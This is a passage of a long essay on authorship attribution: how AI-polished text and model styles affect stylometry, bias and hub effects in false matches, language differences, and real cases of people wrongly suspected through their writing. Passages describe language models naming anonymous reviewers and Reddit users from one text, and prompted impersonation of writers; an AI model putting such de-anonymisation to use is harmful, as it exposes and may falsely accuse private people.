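Authorship attribution assumes that a text carries the habits of the person who sent it. This assumption is weaker when the sender supplies the ideas but a language model chooses many of the words. By late 2024, people were using a model to help write about 18 per cent of the consumer complaints filed with one US body, according to *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026). The same paper describes polished text as more uniform, because the model removes shouting, profanity, repeated punctuation and intensifiers. Those habits might otherwise help distinguish one angry email from another.

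Uniform texts make false matches more likely. If a writing assistant brings everybody's use of "but" closer to the average, their writing differs less, and a threshold that used to flag 1 per cent of innocent people will flag more. Kiefer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Richburg and colleagues suggesting that AI assistance makes authors' writing more similar and increases false positives. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) warns that revision by a model may change the features stylometry depends on without leaving visible traces.

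Assistants also have styles of their own. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had produced each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. It was right for 98 per cent of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the clues were features a stylometrist might count, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's omission of the comma before "and" in a list. If Avery and the real sender use the same assistant, some of the resemblance between their texts may come from the assistant.

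It is still uncertain how much ordinary AI use harms attribution. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in performance on texts from 2023 to 2025, but they did not know which writers had used AI, and fan fiction communities tend to disapprove of it. Rewriting a text doesn't reliably hide who wrote it, because the content still gives clues. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing with AI only partly protected writers from being identified by a language model.

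Analysts can now screen out most wholly generated text. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 identified 96.5 per cent of the fully AI-written ones and never labelled fully human prose as AI-written. It identified only 81.2 per cent of texts in which a model had written or edited prose based on a person's ideas. Some of those edits were very light, but analysts will still sometimes treat a mixed text as one person's writing. They need to check both the known writing and the questioned text, because either may be mixed.

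### Imitation

Someone who deliberately imitates another person's writing can cause a model to attribute the text to that person. Language models are not yet especially good at this kind of imitation. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that text from a model prompted to impersonate someone did not fool the verification methods tested. Mikros reports that GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors could still be distinguished from the real texts, and cites research by Wang and colleagues in which models struggled to reproduce the subtler habits of ordinary writers. Mikros also cites a Japanese study in which a newer model's writing was closer to human writing than an older model's.

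These results are more reassuring for verification than for choosing among five employees. A verification system can reject a poor imitation of Avery's writing as not similar enough, but a system that has to name one of the five will still choose Avery if the imitation is closer to Avery's writing than to anyone else's.

### Where the methods work well

Under favourable conditions, the evidence supports Argamon's view that computational methods are reliable enough for real cases. The Federalist Papers offered nearly all of those conditions: long texts, one genre, the same few years, plenty of known writing and only two candidates. Modern scores are also high for German reviews written within a year of each other, and Llama 3 did well with only ten candidates. It is reasonable to use the technology in a case with several long emails, known emails from the same period and a short, well-supported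 list of suspects. Using it to compare a 200-word threat with shift reports is reasonable only if tests on similar texts show that it works.

The largest recent advance is in the number of possible authors a model can choose from. Desai and colleagues gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates, samples of their writing or internet access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never been made public. It also identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 per cent of those by very active users. On the recent public texts, when it stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

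Confident errors were rare, but some models made them more often than others. Fable 5.2 named the wrong author with at least 80 per cent confidence in 0.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

This method works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. Most warehouse employees have published very little. If one of them sent the email, the model is unlikely to recognise their style, and any name it gives will probably be somebody else's.

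## Who bears the false matches

The 1 per cent rate of false flags in the warehouse example is an average, and the rate can be much higher for some people than for others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 employees learned English as adults, and the system flags 5.5 per cent of the innocent people in this group but only 0.5 per cent of the innocent people among the other 900. There are still about ten false flags, so the overall error rate is the same, but more than half of the false flags fall on a tenth of the staff.

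A flag is then weaker evidence against some people than against others. If the system flags 95 per cent of true authors in both groups, the likelihood ratio is about 17 for someone who learned English as an adult (0.95 / 0.055) and 190 for anyone else (0.95 / 0.005). An expert who reports a ratio of 95 for everybody overstates the evidence against the smaller group more than fivefold.

These numbers are invented, and researchers have only recently started to look for real ones. The two main studies appeared in 2025. One team examined whether certain individuals attract more than their share of false matches, and the other examined whether certain demographic groups do. Neither team knew of an earlier study on its question.

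### People who keep turning up on the list

Pegah Alipoormolabashi, Ajay Patel and Niranjan Balasubramanian studied individuals in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, with money from the HIATUS programme. They propose a measure called the Misattribution Unfairness Index, or MAUI, which compares a system's lists with random ones. If a pool holds N people and each search returns a list of k names, a random list includes any given person with probability k ÷ N. Over Q searches, the expected number of appearances is

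E = (k ÷ N) × Q, rounded up to a whole number.

The index adds up everyone's appearances beyond E. It then divides by the largest total possible, which occurs when the same k people fill every list:

MAUI = sum of max(0, c − E) over all people ÷ (k × (Q − E))

Here c is the number of lists on which a person appears. The index is 0 if nobody appears more often than expected and 1 in the worst case.

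Suppose the warehouse receives ten anonymous emails, all from outsiders, and the system names one of the five employees for each. The expected count per employee is 1/5 × 10 = 2. The system names Avery six times, Blake twice, two others once each, and the fifth employee never. Only Avery exceeds the expected count, by 4. The largest possible excess is 1 × (10 − 2) = 8, so the index is 4 / 8 = 0.5. The index measures how unevenly a system distributes its false matches, not how many it makes. All ten results here are false matches, and they still would be if the system had named each employee twice, which would give an index of 0.

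The researchers tested five models on three collections: 111,396 Reddit users with 25,000 searches, 9,000 bloggers with 2,500 searches, and 20,000 fan fiction authors with 7,500 searches. The table gives each model's recall-at-8, the share of searches that returned the right author in the first eight results, followed by its index for lists of ten.

| Model | Reddit recall | Reddit index | Blogs recall | Blogs index | Fan fiction recall | Fan fiction index |
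|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LUAR | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| MPNet, retrained for authorship | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| StyleDistance | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Accuracy and fairness have no clear relationship here. LUAR was by far the most accurate model on Reddit and had the second-lowest index. On the blogs it was again the most accurate, but its index was the second-highest. The model with the lowest index on all three collections was also the least accurate. An inaccurate model can have a low index because even a useless system that picked names at random would spread its mistakes very evenly.

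Even a random ranking would score above 0 on the index, so low scores need careful interpretation. On Reddit, random lists of ten would include each person 2.2 times on average, and about 8,600 people would appear five times or more by chance. Chance alone would therefore produce an index of roughly 0.05 to 0.14, depending on whether the expected count is three, as the formula gives, or four, which fits the paper's published ratios better. LUAR's 0.12 on Reddit may be partly or wholly due to chance.

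Luck can't explain the extreme cases. Under random ranking, the chance that even one of the 111,396 Reddit users would exceed four times the expected count is below one in ten. With SBERT, 2,582 people exceeded that level, compared with 242 with LUAR and 18 with Wegmann and colleagues' model. The worst-affected person under SBERT appeared about 39 times as often as expected, a figure that is approximate because the ratios don't quite fit the formula.

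SBERT is also a general-purpose model of sentence meaning that wasn't trained to recognise authors, so an investigator would have little reason to choose it. LUAR, however, was built for that purpose, and its worst-affected Reddit user and blogger each appeared about ten times as often as expected.

In any single search of a pool that large, even someone at ten times the usual risk will probably not be on the list. The danger grows with repeated searches of the same database, because the same innocent person may come up in several unrelated cases. A detective who sees the name a second time may take the repetition as a reason for suspicion.

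### Why a central position is risky

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues traced much of the inequality to authors' positions in the embedding space. They averaged all the authors' embeddings to find the centre, then measured each author's distance from it. Authors closer to the centre ranked higher on average for randomly chosen texts. Without this inequality, an author's average rank would not depend on distance from the centre.

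Suppose the anonymous sender's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the centre, and so do most employees' embeddings. Each embedding has a part that points towards the centre and a part that is individual to the writer. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the individual parts of two unrelated writers are nearly perpendicular, so they add almost nothing to the similarity between the writers. That similarity is therefore roughly the product of the two writers' similarities to the centre. For the sender and a typical innocent employee, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

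Now suppose Avery's similarity to the centre is 0.7. Avery's similarity to the sender is then about 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Chance typically moves such scores by only a few hundredths, so Avery will outrank almost every other innocent employee, despite not writing particularly like the sender. The same will happen with later anonymous texts.

Computer scientists call a point like Avery's a hub. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes the same effect for ordinary distances. When all points are almost equally far apart, one that is slightly nearer the average becomes the closest neighbour of many others. Hubs also occur in image embeddings, which *GICDM* (2026) studied. Even in the least affected case, 1 per cent of points appeared among other points' five nearest neighbours over four times as often as average, and a tenth never appeared.

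The real author normally scores well above a hub, because two texts by one person share that person's individual features as well as features common to many writers. Hubs therefore do the most harm when the author is missing from the candidate pool, or when the pool is large enough to include many people besides the author.

Central authors were also harder to find when they had written the text themselves. On both Reddit and the blogs, with all five models, the authors the system found most easily were farther from the centre than those it found least easily. A high rank is therefore weaker evidence against a central author, because other people's texts often rank that author highly and the author's own texts do so less reliably.

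People with a plain, average style may be most at risk, but Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did not examine how the central authors write, partly because anyone trying to evade identification could copy their style. They also don't report whether the same people were at risk under all five models. A second system could clear many of the people the first one listed if the models place different people near the centre, but it would repeat the false match and seem to confirm it if they place the same people there.

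Biometrics researchers have studied this question for longer, and they sort users into a "zoo". *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) describes the categories: sheep match themselves well and others poorly, goats are hard to match, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) argues that these categories depend more on how a particular system is calibrated than on the person. Someone could be a lamb for one iris scanner and a sheep for another. If authorship attribution works the same way, nobody can know their own risk of a false match without knowing which model the police use.

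Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested one method for weakening hubs, mutual proximity, which counts two texts as close only if their similarity is unusually high for both. Suppose Avery's similarity to the email is 0.36 and Blake's is 0.33, so Avery ranks first. Avery's similarity to unrelated texts averages 0.35, so 0.36 is ordinary. Blake's averages 0.25 and usually varies by about 0.03, so 0.33 is unusually high. Mutual proximity would therefore rank Blake higher.

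Nielsen and Hansen combined this method with one that reshapes the embedding space. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the combination reduced hubness by 69 to 83 per cent in four ready-made models, and one model's error rate fell from 31.8 to 28.9 per cent. On two collections where hubs were less of a problem to begin with, the error rate barely changed. All of these tests involved sorting texts by topic, so the benefit for authorship attribution is still untested.

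### People who share the author's traits

In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) studied groups using comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, age or native language in a tag beside their username. The language sample had 161 native English speakers and 250 non-native speakers. The gender sample had 2,991 women, 2,842 men and 1,149 people who described themselves as trans. For age, they compared users born between 1968 and 1972 (Generation X) with users born between 1999 and 2003 (Generation Z), with more than 160 in each group.

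Their classifier counted sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. It learned from about 5,000 words by each person and then attributed ten newer comments, each at least 128 words long, to one of 4, 8 or 16 suspects.

The first two experiments used closed sets. Wyss and Overdorf began by changing the mix of suspects, for example from 16 non-native speakers to 16 native speakers. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, and they concluded that the make-up of the pool has no effect on performance.

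The figures support this well for gender and native language, at least in sets of 8 and 16, but are less clear for age. In sets of 16, the published slope implies that accuracy was at least about eight percentage points lower when all the suspects belonged to Generation X than when none did. The mix of ages accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. The slope was in the same direction in the smaller sets.

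The second experiment compared how often the classifier misattributed texts by members of each group. Wyss and Overdorf used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether two sets of values plausibly come from the same distribution, without assuming that the values follow a bell curve. None of the differences was statistically significant. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the rates are equal, since a real difference may be too small for the test to detect.

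This second experiment also provides little evidence about false accusation, because it measures whose texts the system gets wrong. When the system misattributes a text, the real author escapes identification and the harm falls on the person wrongly matched to it. If a system often misattributed women's texts to men, for example, men would be accused more often and women would be harder to identify.

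In their third experiment, Wyss and Overdorf removed the true author from the pool and recorded whether the person wrongly named belonged to the author's group. If traits made no difference, the wrong names would be split equally between the two groups, because the pools were balanced.

The false matches were not spread evenly. The classifier tended to attribute women's texts to other women and men's texts to other men. This pattern was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level in sets of 4 and 8 suspects and at the 5 per cent level in sets of 16. The published tests for this experiment cover only women and men. The classifier also tended to attribute texts to someone else of the same generation, most clearly in sets of 16 and only partly in sets of 4.

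The native-language test had two versions. In the first, the non-native suspects had various first languages, and their texts were misattributed to other non-native speakers more often than to native speakers, whatever the size of the set. In the second, the non-native suspects all had the same first language, and this tendency was stronger. It was also stronger than the tendency for native speakers' texts to be misattributed to other native speakers, which was not significant in sets of 4 and 8.

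Wyss and Overdorf publish these results as box plots and significance tests, so the size of the effect is hard to give as one number. As an invented example of a moderate effect, suppose eight people are under suspicion, four of them share the absent author's first language, and those four receive 60 per cent of wrong attributions instead of 50. Each of the four then has a 15 per cent chance of being named, against 10 per cent for each of the others. If only one of the eight shared the author's language, the effect on that person might be larger, but Wyss and Overdorf did not test unbalanced pools in this experiment.

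The bias appears only when the author is missing from the candidate pool. In a closed set, which includes the author, the author's own writing is normally the closest match and outweighs any resemblance between people of the same background. Most mistakes happen when the author writes out of character. In one experimental set-up, misclassified comments lay at an average distance of 0.95 from the author's usual writing, against 0.84 for correctly classified ones. When the author is missing, the system attributes every text to the next most similar person, even if the text is typical of its author, so shared background has much more influence. A developer who tests only with closed sets could therefore judge a system fair, and the police could then use it on a pool that lacks the author.

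Older work makes the result for native language plausible. Al-Rfou' (2012), in *Detecting English Writing Styles For Non-native Speakers*, trained a program to recognise native speakers' comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, with 74 per cent accuracy. He also found that speakers of related languages leave similar traces in their English. *Authorship attribution for Differences between Literary Texts* (2023) reports that French novels by five writers of Russian origin resembled one another in vocabulary and differed from those of other French novelists. These writers tended to use words like "this" where "the" would be usual, which makes sense because Russian has no articles. The study is small and literary, but it shows that a habit that looks personal can be shared by people who grew up with the same language.

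The Reddit study used only English texts, from users who had each written at least 6,280 words of long comments. Most of the non-native speakers reported a high level of English, so the sample largely excludes the people whose first language may leave the clearest traces. Some of the bias may also come from topic, because people of the same age or gender may discuss similar subjects and the classifier counted words as well as grammar. That would make no difference to an innocent person on the list, but it would affect how developers should fix the problem.

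Wyss and Overdorf also used a fairly traditional classifier. They avoided LUAR because its training data seemed to overlap with their sample, so their findings don't show how modern style embeddings treat these groups. They could not examine combinations of traits, such as older women who are not native speakers, and they had no data on race, class or education.

### Dialects and other languages

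No published study appears to have tested whether attribution systems confuse people who speak the same dialect, so the evidence comes from related tasks. *Syntactic Variation Across the Grammar* (2023) describes a program that identified North American regional dialects from grammar alone with an F1 of 0.69. Most of its errors were between nearby regions, and more than a tenth were between Ontario and Quebec. Grammar therefore carries information about where a person comes from, and an attribution system that measures grammar is likely to pick some of it up, though how often that leads to a false match is unknown.

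For African American English, the closest evidence comes from research on detecting abusive language. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes earlier findings that detectors rate text as more toxic when it contains features of this dialect. Mikros reports that programs for detecting AI-written text produce many false positives for non-native English speakers, and he wants validation to measure error and bias across diverse populations. Both findings are reasons for caution about authorship attribution, but neither provides an error rate for it. A toxicity detector compares a text with a general idea of abuse, whereas an attribution system compares it with one person's writing.

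More data now exist on other languages, but English still dominates. Of the 59 articles reviewed in *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025), 25 used only English texts, while Arabic and Bangla came next with four articles each. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, note that English collections include up to 1.1 million authors, whereas most collections in other languages have a few hundred authors and only one kind of text.

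Kim and colleagues trained one model on 36 languages and compared it with a model trained only on English. In the other languages it was trained on, the multilingual model's first eight results included the right author in 56 per cent of searches, against 44 per cent for the English-only model. It also beat models trained on a single language in 21 of 22 cases. The gains were largest where data were scarcest, exceeding 15 percentage points for Kazakh and Georgian. An English-trained system is therefore a poor choice for a text in another language. But the non-English texts all came from Wikipedia, and each author in the data wrote in only one language. The study therefore did not test cases like that of a suspect whose known writing is in Georgian but who is accused of writing a threat in English.

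Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) made the broadest comparison in *AuthBench*, using 428,150 documents in ten languages. They tested 47 general-purpose neural models without training them for authorship. The best model for Chinese put a text by the right author among the first five results in 42.5 per cent of searches. The best figures for Korean and Russian were 19.6 and 19.0 per cent. A simple count of character sequences narrowly beat every neural model on Arabic.

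Their verification results come closer to measuring false matches. The equal error rate is a system's error rate at the threshold where it makes false matches and misses real ones at the same rate. The best verifier overall had an equal error rate of 4.2 per cent for Japanese, 5.5 for Korean, 9.6 for English and 11.4 for Russian. Korean was one of the easiest languages for verification, although it was one of the hardest for searching. English was among the hardest for verification.

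The results show that an error rate measured in one language can't be assumed for another, but they don't establish that Russian speakers face nearly three times the risk of Japanese speakers. Huang and colleagues warn that the languages in their collection also differ in genre and text length, so a language may look difficult because its texts are short or mostly from social media. The comparisons also appear to include pairs of texts in different languages, which are easy to tell apart. That would lower the error rates for languages with few texts in the pool, such as Japanese. Consistent with this, the two languages with the most texts, English and Russian, have the highest error rates.

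### Recalling who said something

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of racial bias in naming authors, tested a different task, in which 11 language models had to name who had said or written a given quotation. One of its two test sets had 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other had 7,656 quotations by Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Because models have more information about famous people, the researchers matched the groups for fame, using the number of Google results for each name.

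The best models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were correct about a quarter of the time on the first set. They were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. All the models were most accurate for White men and generally least accurate for Black women.

The researchers also asked the models to summarise the context of a quotation, without asking for its author. The models included a name more often for quotations by White men than for those by the other groups, by 10 points on average compared with Black men and White women and by 15 points compared with Black women. Giving the models the author's name with the quotation narrowed these gaps but didn't close all of them.

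A model can answer such questions without analysing style if its training data included the sentence, or something about it, next to the speaker's name. Similarly, people can attribute "I have a dream" to Martin Luther King from memory, without comparing its function words with those in his letters. An anonymous threat is normally a new text, so a model cannot identify its author by recall.

Berman and colleagues also studied a different harm from false accusation, measuring who fails to get credit for their own words. They did not break down the wrong answers by the race or gender of the people wrongly named, which someone facing a false accusation would need to know. Low accuracy for Black women may or may not mean that the models also rarely attribute other people's quotations to them.

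The audit is most relevant to the language models that Desai and colleagues asked to name an author from a single text without a list of candidates. These models may use both memory and writing style. They can only name people who appear in their training data, so their false matches will fall on people who have published or posted a lot. The audit's quotation results are a reason to check whether the false matches also differ by race and gender.

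### Is equal risk the right standard?

MAUI's standard of fairness is a random ranking, in which everyone in the pool is equally likely to appear on a list for a text they did not write. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues admit that this standard ignores relevant resemblance, such as a shared regional dialect. If an anonymous author writes in a dialect, a useful system should rank people who speak it higher, because they are better candidates than people who don't. They add that ranking people this way can still be unfair in an investigation, because one suspect from a group should not bring scrutiny on all its members.

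Both points are right, because an expression can be strong evidence that the author belongs to a group but very weak evidence against any particular member. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 warehouse employees speak a dialect, and the email contains an expression that 80 per cent of its speakers would have used in such a message, compared with 2 per cent of other people. If one of the 1,000 wrote the email and all were equally likely beforehand, the expression raises the probability that the author is a dialect speaker from 10 per cent to 82 per cent. The probability that any particular speaker wrote it rises only from 0.1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

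Requiring strictly equal risk would therefore throw away useful information. Similarly, if a witness saw a tall man, tall men come under more suspicion than short ones, and few people would call that unfair. But the detective knows that this suspicion is based on height and that thousands of men are tall. A similarity score, by contrast, combines dialect and personal habits in one number, so nobody can see how much of Avery's score comes from being one of the 100 dialect speakers. If the police had already narrowed the pool to dialect speakers because of an accent on the telephone, using the score would also count the same evidence twice.

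A better standard is to use the dialect once, to decide who belongs in the pool, and then compare each candidate with other people who speak it. Isobelle Clarke followed this logic in checking Karvounakis's phrases against English by other Greek speakers. It is reasonable to demand that people who share the relevant background face an equal risk of a false match.

Unlike dialect, the advantage that hubs have in a ranking cannot be defended as evidence of authorship. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues chose their search texts at random, so a person who ranks high for many of them has no special connection with any of their authors, and removing the hubs' advantage loses no evidence.

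Equal risk for individuals can also coexist with serious unfairness to groups. Suppose a system always names someone from the author's own group and spreads its mistakes evenly within that group. The police run 1,000 searches on the 1,000 employees, each for a text by an outsider. If 100 of the texts are in the dialect, each of the 100 dialect speakers receives one false match on average, and so does everyone else. MAUI would be 0, a perfect score. But if the police investigate dialect texts more often, so that they make up 500 of the 1,000 searches, each dialect speaker receives five false matches on average and everyone else about 0.56. The same system now produces a ninefold difference because it always names someone from the author's group and the police chose to pursue more dialect texts.

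Alipoormolabashi and colleagues acknowledge that different search texts could change their results. Wyss and Overdorf's third experiment is better suited to finding this problem because it records who is wrongly identified as the author when the real author belongs to a particular group.

Agreeing to treat groups equally still leaves a choice about what to equalise. In the example at the start, the system flagged 5.5 per cent of innocent people who had learned English as adults and 0.5 per cent of other innocent people. The police could require a higher similarity before flagging anyone in the first group. Suppose this lowers the group's false-flag rate to 0.5 per cent, but also lowers the share of its true authors that the system catches from 95 per cent to 70 per cent. Innocent people in both groups would then face the same risk of being flagged, but guilty people who learned English as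 adults would be more likely to escape than other guilty people.

The alternative is to keep one threshold and report a separate likelihood ratio for each group, 17 for one and 190 for the other. Courts could then give a flag the correct weight for the defendant's group. But the smaller group would still receive more than half of the false flags, which might lead to police interviews and searches.

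The better approach depends on how the result will be used. At trial, jurors mainly need to give a match the right weight, and an accurate likelihood ratio for someone of the defendant's background achieves that. In a search for leads, being on the list can itself do harm, so the rate at which innocent people appear on it matters more. Making that rate equal across groups may be worth missing some authors. Both approaches require police to know each candidate's group and require earlier measurements of the system's false matches for that group. Nobody seems to have published such measurements for dialects or for most first languages.

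## People who came under suspicion because of their writing

Most of the known harm from authorship attribution comes from experts who read texts by eye, or from techniques simple enough to do by hand on graph paper. Machine learning appears late in the record, mainly in one French murder case.

### The cusum technique in British courts

Cusum, short for "cumulative sum", is a manual technique that predates machine learning. Andrew Morton, a Scottish clergyman who had studied the authorship of St Paul's letters, promoted it from the late 1980s. Defence lawyers used it to argue that the police had inserted passages into confessions.

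Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for a murder that his neighbour had committed. The Dial recounts that the linguist Jan Svartvik later re-examined Evans's statements, which the police had written down, and found it unlikely that the most damning parts were in Evans's own words.

A cusum analyst goes through a text sentence by sentence and keeps a running total of how far each sentence's length lies above or below the average:

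cᵢ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xᵢ − x̄)

Here x₁ is the length of the first sentence and x̄ is the average length. The analyst then does the same for a supposedly unconscious habit, such as the number of two- and three-letter words in each sentence, and draws both totals on one chart. The analyst concludes that the text has one author if the lines run together, and that somebody else wrote part of it if they separate.

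In this invented four-sentence confession, short words make up half of each sentence the suspect wrote. In the last two columns, a police officer who uses fewer short words wrote sentences 3 and 4.

| Sentence | Words | Running total | Short words, suspect only | Running total | Short words, officer from sentence 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
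| 3 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With one writer, the short-word total is always half the sentence-length total, so the analyst can make the two lines coincide by doubling the scale of one of them. No change of scale will do this if there are two writers.

But chance can also separate the lines on a cusum chart. If each word has an even chance of being short, a single writer will use six or fewer short words in the last 20 words about 6 per cent of the time. A long confession has many places where this could happen. Analysts had no agreed test for telling a chance gap from one caused by inserted text, and they chose the chart's scale and judged the gap by eye.

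The Court of Appeal in London heard Morton's evidence in July 1991 in the appeal of Thomas McCrossen, who won. Other defendants in England and Ireland also relied on cusum. Independent researchers, including the psychologist David Canter and the statisticians Michael Hilton and David Holmes, soon tested it and did not find it reliable, and its reputation never recovered. Juola recounts that on live television it failed to distinguish a convicted criminal's writing from that of England's Lord Chief Justice.

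Cusum mostly helped people whom the police had already accused, but a false result wrongly implied that the officer who took the statement had fabricated part of it.

### Donald Foster and the Ramsey ransom note

Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, also worked largely by hand. He looked for unusual words, spellings and punctuation, and for traces of what a writer had been reading, then searched electronic text collections to see how rare these features were. He became famous in 1996 for naming the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the novel *Primary Colors*. Klein denied it for months before admitting it.

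In December 1996, somebody killed six-year-old JonBenét Ramsey at her home in Boulder, Colorado, and left a ransom note of more than two pages. In 1997 Foster, who was then following the case from a distance, wrote to the girl's mother, Patsy Ramsey, that he was certain of her innocence and would stake his professional reputation on it. According to press reports, he had also become convinced that an anonymous contributor to an internet forum was JonBenét's adult half-brother. The contributor was a woman in North Carolina with no connection to the family.

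Foster then began working for the Boulder police. In 1998, after comparing the note with Patsy Ramsey's writing, he told them that she had written it. His earlier letter came to light and ruined him as a witness. He had reached opposite conclusions about the same person, with great confidence both times. He had more of her writing the second time, which is a good reason to change his mind but also suggests that he should have been less certain the first time.

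Prosecutors never charged Patsy Ramsey, who died in 2006. Two years later, the district attorney apologised to the family and cleared them of suspicion based on DNA evidence. Foster's identification of the forum contributor counts as a proven false match, but his second opinion does not, because nobody has established who wrote the note.

In his literary scholarship, Donald Foster had also attributed a 1612 funeral elegy to Shakespeare, but in 2002 he accepted that John Ford was the more likely author.

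### Steven Hatfill and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI consulted Foster. The letters themselves contained very little to analyse, since each had fewer than 30 words, most of them slogans.

In October 2003 Foster published an article in *Vanity Fair* that pointed towards Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the US Army's biological defence laboratory. Foster went well beyond style, combining the letters with a series of hoax letters, Hatfill's unpublished novel about a biological attack, and records of where Hatfill had lived and travelled. Given Foster's reputation, a reader could easily take this for linguistic evidence, although much of it was circumstantial evidence that any journalist could have assembled.

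Hatfill was already under suspicion when Foster's article appeared. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, had publicly called him a "person of interest" in August 2002, and FBI agents had been following him. The article added an expert's authority to the accusation. Hatfill sued Foster, the magazine's publisher and Vassar for defamation, and the parties settled in 2007 on undisclosed terms.

Hatfill also sued the US government for leaking information about him, and it settled in 2008 for about $5.8 million. The settlement compensated him for the government's conduct as a whole, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the language analysis. In August 2008 the Justice Department told his lawyer that he had not been involved in the attacks. It attributed them to another Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, who had killed himself days earlier.

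### Andrej Holm's vocabulary

In Germany, a search for shared vocabulary helped lead federal police to suspect the wrong man. They were looking for members of the *militante gruppe*, a left-wing organisation that set fire to vehicles and buildings and published long statements explaining why. Investigators searched the internet for terms in the statements, including "gentrification" and "precarisation", and found them in the work of Andrej Holm, a Berlin sociologist who studied housing.

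The police used a keyword search, not stylometry or machine learning. They put Holm under surveillance for months and arrested him on 31 July 2007 on suspicion of belonging to a terrorist organisation. The arrest rested on more than his vocabulary, since he had met a man whom the police accused of trying to burn army lorries. Academics in several countries protested, including the sociologists Richard Sennett and Saskia Sassen. They objected, among other things, that the authorities had counted a fellow suspect's intellectual ability to write the group's texts and his access to libraries against him.

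Holm spent about three weeks in custody. In October 2007 the Federal Court of Justice cancelled the arrest warrant because the evidence did not support a strong suspicion that he belonged to the group. Prosecutors closed the investigation in 2010 without charging him.

The mistake was to treat the terms as distinctive when they were rare in the general population but common among urban sociologists. The same mistake arises with any shared professional vocabulary. A search engine makes it more likely because it finds the people who use a term most, who are usually those who study the subject.

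### The Grégory case

On 16 October 1984, searchers found four-year-old Grégory Villemin drowned in the Vologne river in eastern France with his hands and feet tied. Anonymous letters and telephone calls had tormented his family for years. The day after his death, his father received a letter whose writer claimed the killing as an act of revenge.

Suspicion based on the letters did great damage before anyone used stylometry. Handwriting experts first implicated Bernard Laroche, a cousin of Grégory's father. A judge released Laroche, and in March 1985 Grégory's father shot him dead. That same month, handwriting experts named Grégory's mother, Christine Villemin, as the likely author. A judge charged her with murder, she spent time in jail, and a court did not clear her until 1993. She was still dealing with the accusation in October 2026, when Planet.fr reported that she was suing a former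 journalist for defamation.

In 2017 investigators turned to Grégory's great-aunt, Jacqueline Jacob, and her husband, Marcel. The Dijon prosecutor cited improved handwriting analysis and other evidence, according to Mediapart's *Elderly French couple under investigation over 1984 child murder*. A judge placed both under formal investigation for kidnapping leading to death. In France, this status means a judge sees serious or consistent signs of involvement, but it need not lead to a trial. The couple denied any part in the crime, and a court annulled the judge's decision in 2018 because of a procedural error.

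OrphAnalytics then compared the vocabulary, spelling and sentence structure of the letters. Its 2020 report pointed to Jacqueline Jacob, and part of it leaked to the press. In 2023 the company delivered a second report, on another anonymous letter.

Its head, Claude-Alain Roten, is a microbiologist who adapted the software from a genome analysis tool. In *A scientist at the service of integrity*, an interview with his old university, UNIL, he calls the method "a machine learning analysis", which makes this the clearest known use of machine learning in a murder accusation. He says that a match indicates that the texts "were most likely written by the same person", but also that in legal cases "we do not provide evidence, but an analysis of proximity of styles".

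The second description is much more modest and easier to defend. Two texts can be similar in style because one person wrote both, or because their authors grew up in the same valley, left school at the same age and belong to the same family. To turn that similarity into a probability of authorship, an analyst has to know how closely the writing of other people with that background would match.

The claim-of-responsibility letter is also a problem because it contains only about two dozen words. In a letter that short, a writer who uses a particular function word 10 times per 1,000 words would leave it out about four times in five, and a writer who uses it half as often would leave it out about nine times in ten, so its absence barely distinguishes them. The earlier letters offer more text, but using them to identify who wrote the last one requires assuming that the same person wrote them all,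 and investigators have long suspected that the family had more than one tormentor.

#### From the report to the formal investigation

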